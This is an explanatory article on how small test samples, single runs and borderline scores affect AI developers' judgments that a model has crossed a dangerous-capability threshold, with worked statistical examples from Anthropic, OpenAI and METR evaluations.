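# Small samples, single runs and borderline scores in judgments that an AI model has crossed a risk threshold

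## How does a test score become a judgment about a risk threshold?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for abilities that could help someone do great harm. They worry most about help with biological and chemical weapons, skill at breaking into computer systems, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Many have a published safety policy that ties test results to action by setting one or more *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Company officials then make a *determination*, a formal judgment that a model has or has not reached a threshold. Twelve companies had such policies by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against risk-management practice in aviation, nuclear power and other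 industries.

In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore required stronger safeguards. The tests behind such judgments are often small, with a few dozen problems, a handful of human participants, or sometimes a single attempt at each problem.

### From a feared harm to a decision

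Developers can't test for the harm itself, so they ask which ability in a model would make the harm noticeably more likely, and they write that ability down as a threshold. They build or buy tests whose tasks resemble parts of the ability. (A *task* is one problem in a test, so a test with 33 questions has 33 tasks. A *run* is one attempt by the model at a task or a test.) For each test, they may pick a *cutoff*, a score that they treat as a warning sign or as reassurance. Officials then weigh the scores alongside expert opinion and any other evidence, and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

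Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal process as an if-then rule. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a test score. If the indicator reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and the developer should have an argument for why safeguards at that level keep the remaining risk tolerable. Stelling and colleagues also want the cutoffs to include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

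Developers may conclude from a low score that a model lacks a capability (a *rule-out*), or from a high score that it has the capability (a *rule-in*). The two conclusions need different tests. If a model reliably fails an easy but essential part of a dangerous activity, it probably cannot carry out the whole activity, so the failure supports a rule-out. Success on the same task is much weaker evidence for a rule-in, because the model may still fail at the rest of the activity. A failed rule-out therefore leaves open whether the model has the capability. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on internal test results and expert assessments. It reached the rule-in three and a half weeks later, after further evidence.

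Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes in more detail how a company gets from scores to a decision. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including versions without safety training, which would not refuse dangerous requests. Different snapshots did better in different fields, so as a precaution the company put the scores of every snapshot into one capability report. A second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critique of the report. The report and the critique went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who made the decision together. No single score settled it, and they gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that it needed them.

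### How the policies word their thresholds, and who decides

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences.

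The fourth threshold, for automated research, is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance as far in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate, with automation a plausible major cause. The word "expect" allows the company to determine that it has met the threshold without support from tests of any existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic made such a determination, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and had called that assessment uncertain.

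OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability: a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented new routes. The company must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these levels to three areas of capability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the events of summer 2026.

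Cybersecurity shows how much the wordings differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' texts. OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, such as automating an entire attack against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold, in its September 2025 policy, depends on real-world consequences and requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". (*Uplift* is how much better people do at something with the model than without it.) Anthropic has no cyber threshold. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's, and neither company would have made a mistake. A test can come fairly close to showing that a model can automate an attack, but estimating expected harm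 requires further assumptions about attackers and victims.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are informed afterwards. Their approval is required only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee determinations. Across the twelve policies, Stelling and colleagues often found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

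These officials have a lot of room for judgment. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests. It now asks for a positive argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, on the grounds that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or set off alarms too early. Fixed tests do have these problems, but without them outsiders cannot tell beforehand which score would change the company's judgment. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

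### Two ways to be wrong

Officials can miss a capability that the model has, and the company then releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. They can also declare a capability that the model lacks, which leads the company to burden a harmless model with strong safeguards.

A miss is usually worse than a false alarm. Stelling and colleagues note that some of the harms could be irreversible or global, which removes the chance to learn from accidents as aviation did. A false alarm wastes money and time and leads to some refused requests from legitimate users, but the company can reverse it once better evidence arrives. Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, which is a serious but limited burden.

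Let *p* be the probability officials assign to the model having the capability, *M* the loss from a miss, and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Strong safeguards have an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and weak ones have an expected loss of *p* × *M*. Strong safeguards therefore have the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/20. Officials should then use strong safeguards unless they are at least 95% sure that the model lacks the capability, so "probably safe" is far from enough for a rule-out.

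The factor of 19 is invented, and Anthropic's policy has no real figure to replace it. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. One argument supports a smaller ratio. Anthropic contends that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, so one company's excessive caution could make the world less safe. This argument is stronger if a false alarm leads to a pause than if it leads only to extra monitoring.

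Misjudging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold does not necessarily lead to disaster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic missed the crossing, though early-warning thresholds exist so that a company can discover such a mistake late without a disaster resulting.

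### What six out of ten means

Take an invented test with 10 tasks. The model makes one run at each and solves 6, a score of 60%.

The ten tasks are a *sample* from a much larger pool of similar tasks that the developer could have used. The developer wants to know the success rate over the whole pool, but another ten tasks might well have given 4 successes or 8. The *standard error* measures how much such scores typically differ from the true rate. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 6 successes in 10 tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10, or about 15 percentage points.

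A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. The simplest method takes about two standard errors on each side of the score, which gives 30% to 90%. The usual label, "95%", means that if many developers each drew their own tasks and computed a range this way, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true rate. With only ten tasks, the actual share is somewhat lower. An exact calculation gives 26% to 88%, which is about as wide. The model might fail most tasks of this kind or solve nearly all of them.

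*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects something that is there. Suppose that a dangerous model would solve 80% of the pool and a harmless one 50%, and that the developer treats 7 or more successes in 10 tasks as the warning sign. A dangerous model would then reach the cutoff 88% of the time, so the test's power is 88% and it misses a dangerous model 12% of the time. The table shows the effect of moving the cutoff or adding tasks.

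| Test | Dangerous model stays below the cutoff (miss) | Harmless model reaches the cutoff (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, cutoff at 7 | 12% | 17% |
| 10 tasks, cutoff at 6 | 3% | 38% |
| 40 tasks, cutoff at 28 | 4% | 1% |

The model that solved 6 tasks counts as reassuring if the cutoff is 7 but triggers a warning if the cutoff is 6. Lowering the cutoff reduces misses but increases false alarms, which a developer may reasonably accept if misses are their main concern. Reducing both errors at once requires more tasks.

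### Three questions, one score

The 60% could be an answer to any of three questions, and they carry very different uncertainties.

If the question is only how the model does on these exact ten tasks, the tasks are fixed and chance comes only from the model, which may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. More runs reduce this uncertainty. Suppose the developer repeats the whole test 100 times and the model solves the same six tasks every time. With 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, the developer can be confident that the model's success rate on this set is 60%.

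For a safety policy, though, officials normally want to know how the model does on *all* tasks of this kind, and the 100 repetitions add almost nothing to that estimate. The developer still has only ten tasks, so the range still runs from roughly 30% to 90%. Treating the 1,000 attempts as 1,000 different tasks in the formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points, which is ten times too small for this question. The formula also assumes that the ten tasks resemble a random draw from the pool. If the developer kept the ten that were easiest to grade, the interval does not account for that selection.

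Anterola and colleagues use results from a cyber range, a practice network on which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack, as the best public proxy for this kind of ability. They caution that success on the range is not a direct estimate of success in actual crime. One reason is that the range has a fixed entry point to keep results comparable, whereas a real attacker has to find one.

Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the damage per success, then adjusting for how openly the company releases the model. At most, a test score helps estimate the chance of success. The other quantities must come from crime data and expert judgment. They describe their values as illustrative, with the weakest evidence for the effect of release conditions, and they found too little evidence to propose any number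 for biological weapons.

Sampling statistics address only the first two questions. If the developer used a thousand tasks instead of ten, it would know the model's success rate on tasks of that kind to within about three percentage points, but it would still have to argue separately that people who succeed at such tasks can do the harm.

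## How much can a few tasks show?

Specialised tests rarely have a thousand tasks, because experts have to write the tasks and often grade the answers. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 legal documents that cost about $2 million to label. It also mentions FrontierMath, for which more than 60 mathematicians helped to produce about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

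Each extra task also adds less precision than the one before. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tasks. At a score of 50%, the simple 95% range extends 31 percentage points each way with 10 tasks, 15 with 40, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this reasoning to tests of language models. He thought the field had largely ignored how other sciences analyse experiments. He proposed treating a test's questions as a random sample from an unseen, infinitely large population, and reporting the standard error with each score.

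Nobody really draws test questions at random from an infinite population, as Miller assumes. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which tests AI agents that operate phone apps. They picked the 15 apps by hand, so they treat the apps as fixed and only the tasks within each app as a sample. But a developer judging a risk threshold can't limit its conclusions to what it chose to test, because an attacker isn't limited to the developer's list of tasks. Miller's assumption is therefore more useful here.

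### Better ranges for small tests

The simple range of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller assumes a large number of questions when he argues for this method. Bowyer and colleagues agree with him that scores need error bars, but argue against computing them this way for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks, using models whose true success rates they knew, and counted how often the range contained the true rate. Even with 100 tasks, ranges meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

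The method does worst when a model solves nearly all of the tasks or nearly none. Suppose a model would solve 90% of a large pool of tasks, and a developer gives it ten of them. It will solve all ten about 35% of the time, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero and a range from 100% to 100%. Over many such tests, the "95%" range would contain the true rate of 90% only about 65% of the time. The same problem occurs when a model solves none of the tasks.

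Statisticians solved this problem long ago. Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, goes through every possible true rate and asks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that belongs to *that rate* rather than to the score. After ten successes in ten tasks, a true rate of 90% stays in the range, because its standard error is 9.5 points and the score is only 10 points away. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, with *z* = 1.96, the ends of the range are:

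(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The middle of this range is roughly the score the model would have had with two more successes and two more failures.

The *exact* method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, does not use the bell curve. For each possible true rate, it computes the probability of scoring at least as high as the observed score, and the probability of scoring at least as low. It drops the rate if either probability is below 2.5%. Exact ranges contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer Wilson's method, or a Bayesian range that treats all success rates as equally likely before updating on the results.

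The table compares the methods. Its last column gives the chance that each method's range contains the true rate when a model with a true rate of 90% takes a ten-task test.

| Method | Range for 9 of 10 | Range for 17 of 33 | Chance of containing a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 71% to 109% | 34% to 69% | 65% |
| Wilson | 60% to 98% | 35% to 67% | 93% |
| Exact | 55% to 99.7% | 34% to 69% | 99% |

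For scores near the middle of the scale the choice of method hardly matters, even with only 33 tasks.

### Seventeen of 33 questions

The score of 17 out of 33 comes from a test Anthropic reported in May 2025. Biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and outside experts graded the model's answers against those of people, including specialists with PhDs. To reach Anthropic's cutoff, the model had to do at least as well as the specialists on 27 questions, or 82%, and Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17.

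Thirty-three questions are few, but they are enough here because the model's score is 30 points below the 82% cutoff. The exact confidence interval runs from 34% to 69%. If the model's true rate were 82%, it would score 17 or lower about once in 14,000 such tests. Even five wins on a ten-question test would have given an interval of 19% to 81%, just short of the cutoff.

Anthropic worried instead that human grading made this test's scores unreliable. A confidence interval doesn't account for grading errors, but to hide a true score of 27, the graders would have had to wrongly mark the model down on 10 of the 16 questions it didn't win. A consistent bias against the model's answers might do that, but careless grading wouldn't, because it would also mark some answers too high.

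The other models' scores are more puzzling. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 17, and two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and an updated Claude Sonnet 3.5, each scored 18. The newer models may have known no more about these particular questions. But Claude Opus 4 was clearly stronger on several other biology tests, so this test may also be poor at detecting improvement. In that case, the low score would be weaker evidence of safety than the interval suggests.

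### An average of 16.6 out of 42 problems

Anthropic's second test had more tasks and many more runs, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The company wanted to know whether its models could reliably complete most software tasks that would take one of its entry-level engineers two to eight hours. It used SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bugs from Python projects, and selected the 42 valid problems that would take a person more than an hour to fix. The cutoff was an average of more than 21 problems (50%) solved per run, over ten runs. Claude Opus 4 averaged 16.6 (39.5%).

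The model is below the cutoff on these 42 problems. Its average over ten independent runs is 4.4 problems short, and the standard error of that average due to chance is at most about one problem.

For *all* problems of this kind, the range can be as wide as 25% to 54% by the simple method, or 26% to 55% by Wilson's, both of which include 50%. The ranges are this wide if the model solves the same problems on every run. If many of the individual results vary by chance, averaging ten runs removes some of that variation, so the range is narrower and might exclude 50%. Anthropic published the average without a range, so a reader can't tell which is the case.

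Anthropic wanted to know about its own engineering work. For that purpose, the 42 problems are a sample, and probably not a random one, even though they include every valid problem in SWE-bench Verified above the one-hour mark. They also start at one hour of work rather than two. If the score had stayed at 39.5%, Anthropic would have needed about 84 problems to push 50% out of the simple range in the worst case. SWE-bench Verified had no more problems of this difficulty, so the company would have had to find the rest elsewhere.

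### When tasks are related

All the ranges so far assume that the tasks are independent, but often they aren't. If five questions are about the same text, a model that interprets the text correctly will tend to get all five right, so the fifth answer adds little to what the first four showed.

Miller corrects for this with a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for how strongly results within a group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test that repeats the same 250 problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

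Survey researchers have a quick way to estimate the loss, called the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks in each group, and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would provide as much information. When *ρ* is 1, each group counts as a single task.

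*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this arithmetic against real test results. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of school mathematics problems, with the names and numbers changed, and *ρ* among variants of the same problem was 0.74. A test with ten variants of each of ten problems therefore has a design effect of 7.7, so its 100 tasks are worth about 13 independent ones. Ranges calculated without accounting for the grouping contained the correct value only 51% of the time.

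Software bugs were much less alike. Qiu estimated a *ρ* of only 0.037 for SWE-bench Verified, which draws its 500 tasks from 12 software projects. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random from the whole set.

These figures give a rough idea of how far to trust Anthropic's two tests. If the 42 software problems were spread evenly over the 12 projects, with a *ρ* like Qiu's, they would be equivalent to about 39 independent problems. If they were concentrated in a few projects, the number would be lower. The weapons test has a larger margin. Its range would come close to the cutoff only if its 33 questions were equivalent to about ten independent ones. That would happen if, say, the questions came in groups of four that resembled each other as closely as variants of a single mathematics problem. The reduction is unlikely to be that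 large, but only someone who has seen the questions could check.

Correcting for related tasks is hardest when a test has only a few groups, which is also when the correction matters most. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered formula also gives ranges that are too narrow on small tests. A common alternative is to redraw whole groups at random from the test and see how much the score varies. In Qiu's experiments, the ranges from this method contained the right answer 53% of the time with two software projects and never with one, because every redraw picked the same project.

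Qiu solves this by taking *ρ* from other systems' results on the same tasks. The published results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Any one system could differ a good deal from the typical one. Developers often give the same tests to successive models, so they should already have the data for this.

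All of these methods, however, estimate a model's *average* success rate. A random sample is enough for that, whatever goes on inside the model. Better arithmetic can't turn that estimate into a claim about *every* task, because the exceptions may all be in a small group of tasks that the testers never tried. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that, for broad classes of models, no practical number of tests can rule this out without further assumptions about how the model works.

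The proof concerns models that seem perfect but have hidden failures. The reverse case is more worrying for a rule-out, since a model that fails most tasks of some kind might still be good at one variety. If that variety is dangerous by itself, the developer needs to test the model on enough tasks of that variety. A reassuring average over 42 mixed problems may include only three or four of them.

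### METR's time horizon and the shortage of long tasks

Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that counting solved tasks also treats an easy task and a hard one as equally informative. Designers of school and university exams have long used models that take each question's difficulty into account. METR does something similar with its *time horizon*, a widely quoted measure of how capable AI systems are. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

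*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then has each model attempt every task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It fits a curve for the chance of success as tasks get longer and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

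This works well while a model's horizon is in the middle of the range of task lengths. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, so o3 had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than its horizon. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models and reported that the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

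Estimates of a model's time horizon become less certain when the model can do most of the tasks, including the long ones. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end. Many shorter tasks constrained the lower end, but the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so little remained to limit the upper end.

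An invented example shows how sensitive the result becomes. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and the set has ten eight-hour tasks and none longer. For simplicity, the curve runs through only two points, the model's success rates on the one-hour and eight-hour tasks.

| Eight-hour tasks solved | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 8 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 13 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 29 hours |

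Solving one more task raises the estimate from 13 hours to 29. METR's actual curve uses the whole set of tasks, so a single task moves it less. But once a model solves more than half of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the last data point, at a task length that depends on the curve's exact slope.

The interval's long upper side is a problem for safety decisions. For a rule-out, the developer has to show that the horizon is *below* some length, and an upper end of 66 hours would rule out very little. The lower end does support a rule-in, because METR could be fairly confident that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about five hours half the time.

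The next record had the same weakness. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of METR's range, where METR cautioned that measurements were noisy. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't have helped much, because METR needed longer ones. These are slow and expensive to make, since someone has to work on each one for days to time it.

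METR has since partly filled the gap with an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, whose human times are partly estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

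If those second-hand figures are accurate, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 may have been about right too, despite its very wide interval. Astra came out about seven months later, and at that pace 12 hours would have grown to about 46, close to a working week. This is only a loose check, because the doubling time may depend partly on the February estimate.

Making the tasks longer doesn't settle whether they are the right ones. Witkin's main complaints in *Against the METR graph* are that the original tasks were unrealistic and that METR based its human completion times on a very small and biased group of people. METR has acknowledged several ways in which its tasks differ from real work, including that all of the original tasks could be scored automatically and none involved dealing with other agents. The new results suggest that these differences matter. Newsroom America reports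 that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the tests useful.

Witkin's point about the human times matters more for thresholds than for trends. If METR's testers were unusually slow, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time would hardly change. But a developer who compared a horizon with a fixed number of hours would get the wrong answer, however many tasks the models had attempted.

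## How much does a score change from run to run?

METR gives a model about eight attempts at each task. A single attempt can badly mislead. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks, each attempt in a fresh copy of the computer environment. On one task, a small model succeeded once and GLM-5.2, one of the strongest openly available models, succeeded 29 times. A tester who gave each model one attempt at that task would miss the small model's success 97% of the time and see GLM-5.2 fail about 9% of the time.

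### Why the same model gives different results

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking it at random from the likely candidates. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the likeliest token, so the same input should give the same output. In practice the output often varies, because tiny rounding differences can change which token is likeliest. These differences depend on the hardware and on how the system batches requests.

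In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores change from run to run on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs from which Anthropic took its 42 problems. They tested three models in a total of 12 setups and ran each setup ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the setup. Scores still varied between runs when the temperature was set to zero.

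Small early differences can decide how an attempt ends. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. In one attempt, it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, read the code more carefully and solved the task. Two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

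Longer tasks leave more room for scores to vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, results varied most on complex tasks across several applications and least on simple tasks in one. In an invented example, a model must get all 32 steps of an attack right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes 19% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it completes 52%. The example is too simple, because real agents recover from some mistakes, but it shows how much a little extra reliability can matter.

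Different graders can give the same answer different marks. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) turned a detective board game into a reasoning test and had five people mark sample answers from 0 to 3. Two people gave exactly the same mark 88.6% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with people almost as often, at 87.4%. Averaging several graders' marks reduces this noise, but neither that nor repeating the test removes a bias that all the graders share.

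Scores also change between training snapshots, since each snapshot is a slightly different model. Extra runs on one snapshot make the estimate of its score more precise, but they don't directly measure the next snapshot's score.

### Tasks and runs in one formula

The *variance* of a score is the square of its standard error. Variances from unrelated sources add up, and Miller uses this to separate the effect of chance in choosing the tasks from its effect in running them.

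Suppose a test has *n* tasks chosen at random from a pool, and the model makes *K* runs at each task. Its long-run success rate on a task is *x*, which might be 1 in 32 for one task and 29 in 32 for another. The variance of these rates across the whole pool is the *between-task* variance, *B*. The test averages over *n* such rates, so the choice of tasks contributes *B*/*n* to the variance of the score.

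Even with the tasks fixed, each run is a matter of chance. One attempt at a task with success rate *x* has a variance of *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Call the average of this over the pool *W* (*within-task* variance). The test averages over *n* × *K* attempts, so the runs contribute *W*/*nK*. Together:

variance of the score = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

The number of tasks divides both terms of the variance, but the number of runs divides only the second, so adding runs cannot bring the variance below *B*/*n*.

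For tasks that a model either solves or fails, *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall success rate. With one run per task, the formula therefore reduces to the ordinary one, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. So the ordinary formula already covers both kinds of luck in a single run, but it gives too wide a range for an average over many runs.

The extra runs help more when *W* is large relative to *B*. If the model had the same success rate on every task, *B* would be zero and a repeat would help as much as a new task. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, *W* would be zero and repeats would not help at all. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had the second case with its longest cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six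 on every run. Only new tasks could have shown the limit of its ability.

Miller works out a case in between, where the success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. The table applies these values to tests of different sizes.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Attempts in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 11.2 points |
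| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.0 points |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 9.1 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |

Forty tasks with one run each give a more precise score than ten tasks with any number of runs. For a fixed number of attempts, using new tasks is never less precise than repeating old ones. Repeats are much cheaper, though, because they need only computing time, and the first few bring most of the gain in precision.

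Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove *W*. At temperature zero, a model always gives the answer it favours, so on a true-or-false question a 60% chance of being right becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. This turns the randomness within each question into larger differences between questions, which repeated runs cannot average out. In Miller's example, *B* triples. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the bugs at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A developer who tested only at zero would have understated the model's ability by about a third, making it easier to wrongly rule out that the model had crossed a risk threshold.

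Repeated runs can also give similar scores because they all start from exactly the same state. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a leading model's successful actions on a computer-use test and replayed them with a script that took no input from the screen. The script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the model. On a test that varied the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. Varying the starting conditions between runs therefore introduces some of the variation that a real user or attacker would meet.

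### How large the two parts are in practice

A developer can estimate *W* by running each task twice. The two runs disagree with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), so *W* is half the share of tasks on which they disagree.

*SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent on the same 300 software bugs. The totals ranged only from 17.3% to 18.7%, but the agent fixed a partly different set of bugs each time. The results imply that two runs typically disagreed on about 12% of the bugs, which makes *W* about 0.06, or 40% of the variance of a single attempt. With that much randomness, the totals should have had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Their actual standard deviation was 0.49 points, so they happened to land unusually close together. An estimate of the noise based on those six totals would have been almost three times too small. The task-by-task results give a better estimate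 because they contain 300 comparisons instead of six.

The same calculation works on the newer agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which makes *W* about half of the total variance. For Devstral-2, a stronger model that averaged 63.5%, *W* was about a quarter of the total. These shares are rough because each setup had only ten runs.

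Leelawat and Griffin's detective test comes out near the lower figure. It has 37 questions, and they gave two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, five complete runs each. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 3. The scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, and dividing that by the square root of 37 gives a standard error of 0.15 from the choice of questions. Adding the two variances gives a total uncertainty of 0.17 for a single run:

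√(0.08² + 0.15²) = 0.17

Averaging five runs would reduce the total uncertainty only to about 0.15, while using five times as many questions, with one run each, would reduce it to about 0.07. Both figures hold only if the questions are independent. The 37 questions belong to only 11 stories, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Many cutoffs compare a model with people, so the result also depends on which people happened to be tested. Leelawat and Griffin placed GPT-4.1 at the 53rd percentile of human ability, based on five students. The 95% range was 45 to 61 if only the runs varied, 34 to 71 if only the questions varied, and 1 to 82 if only the students varied. More runs would therefore have reduced the uncertainty less than more questions or more students.

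*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rightly warns against assuming that the spread on SWE-bench Verified applies to every test. The spread depends partly on the size of the test. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5 points on 42 tasks of the same kind, or two tasks more or less from one run to the next. On a very small test, a single task can decide the outcome. In an example from the same paper, one setup led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks in a single run, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300.

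### Back to the 42 software problems

These shares help narrow the range for Claude Opus 4's average of 16.6 out of 42, which Anthropic took over ten runs. The worst-case range was 25% to 54%. If half of the variance came from the runs, as with DeepSWE-preview, the range would be 28.5% to 50.5%. If a quarter did, it would be 26.5% to 52.5%. Both ranges still narrowly include the 50% cutoff.

More than ten runs would hardly have helped. In the more favourable case, unlimited runs would have lowered the upper end from 50.5% to 50.0%. The remaining uncertainty came from having only 42 problems. This assumes that Claude Opus 4's results varied about as much as those of the models in the study. Anthropic could check that assumption against its own records.

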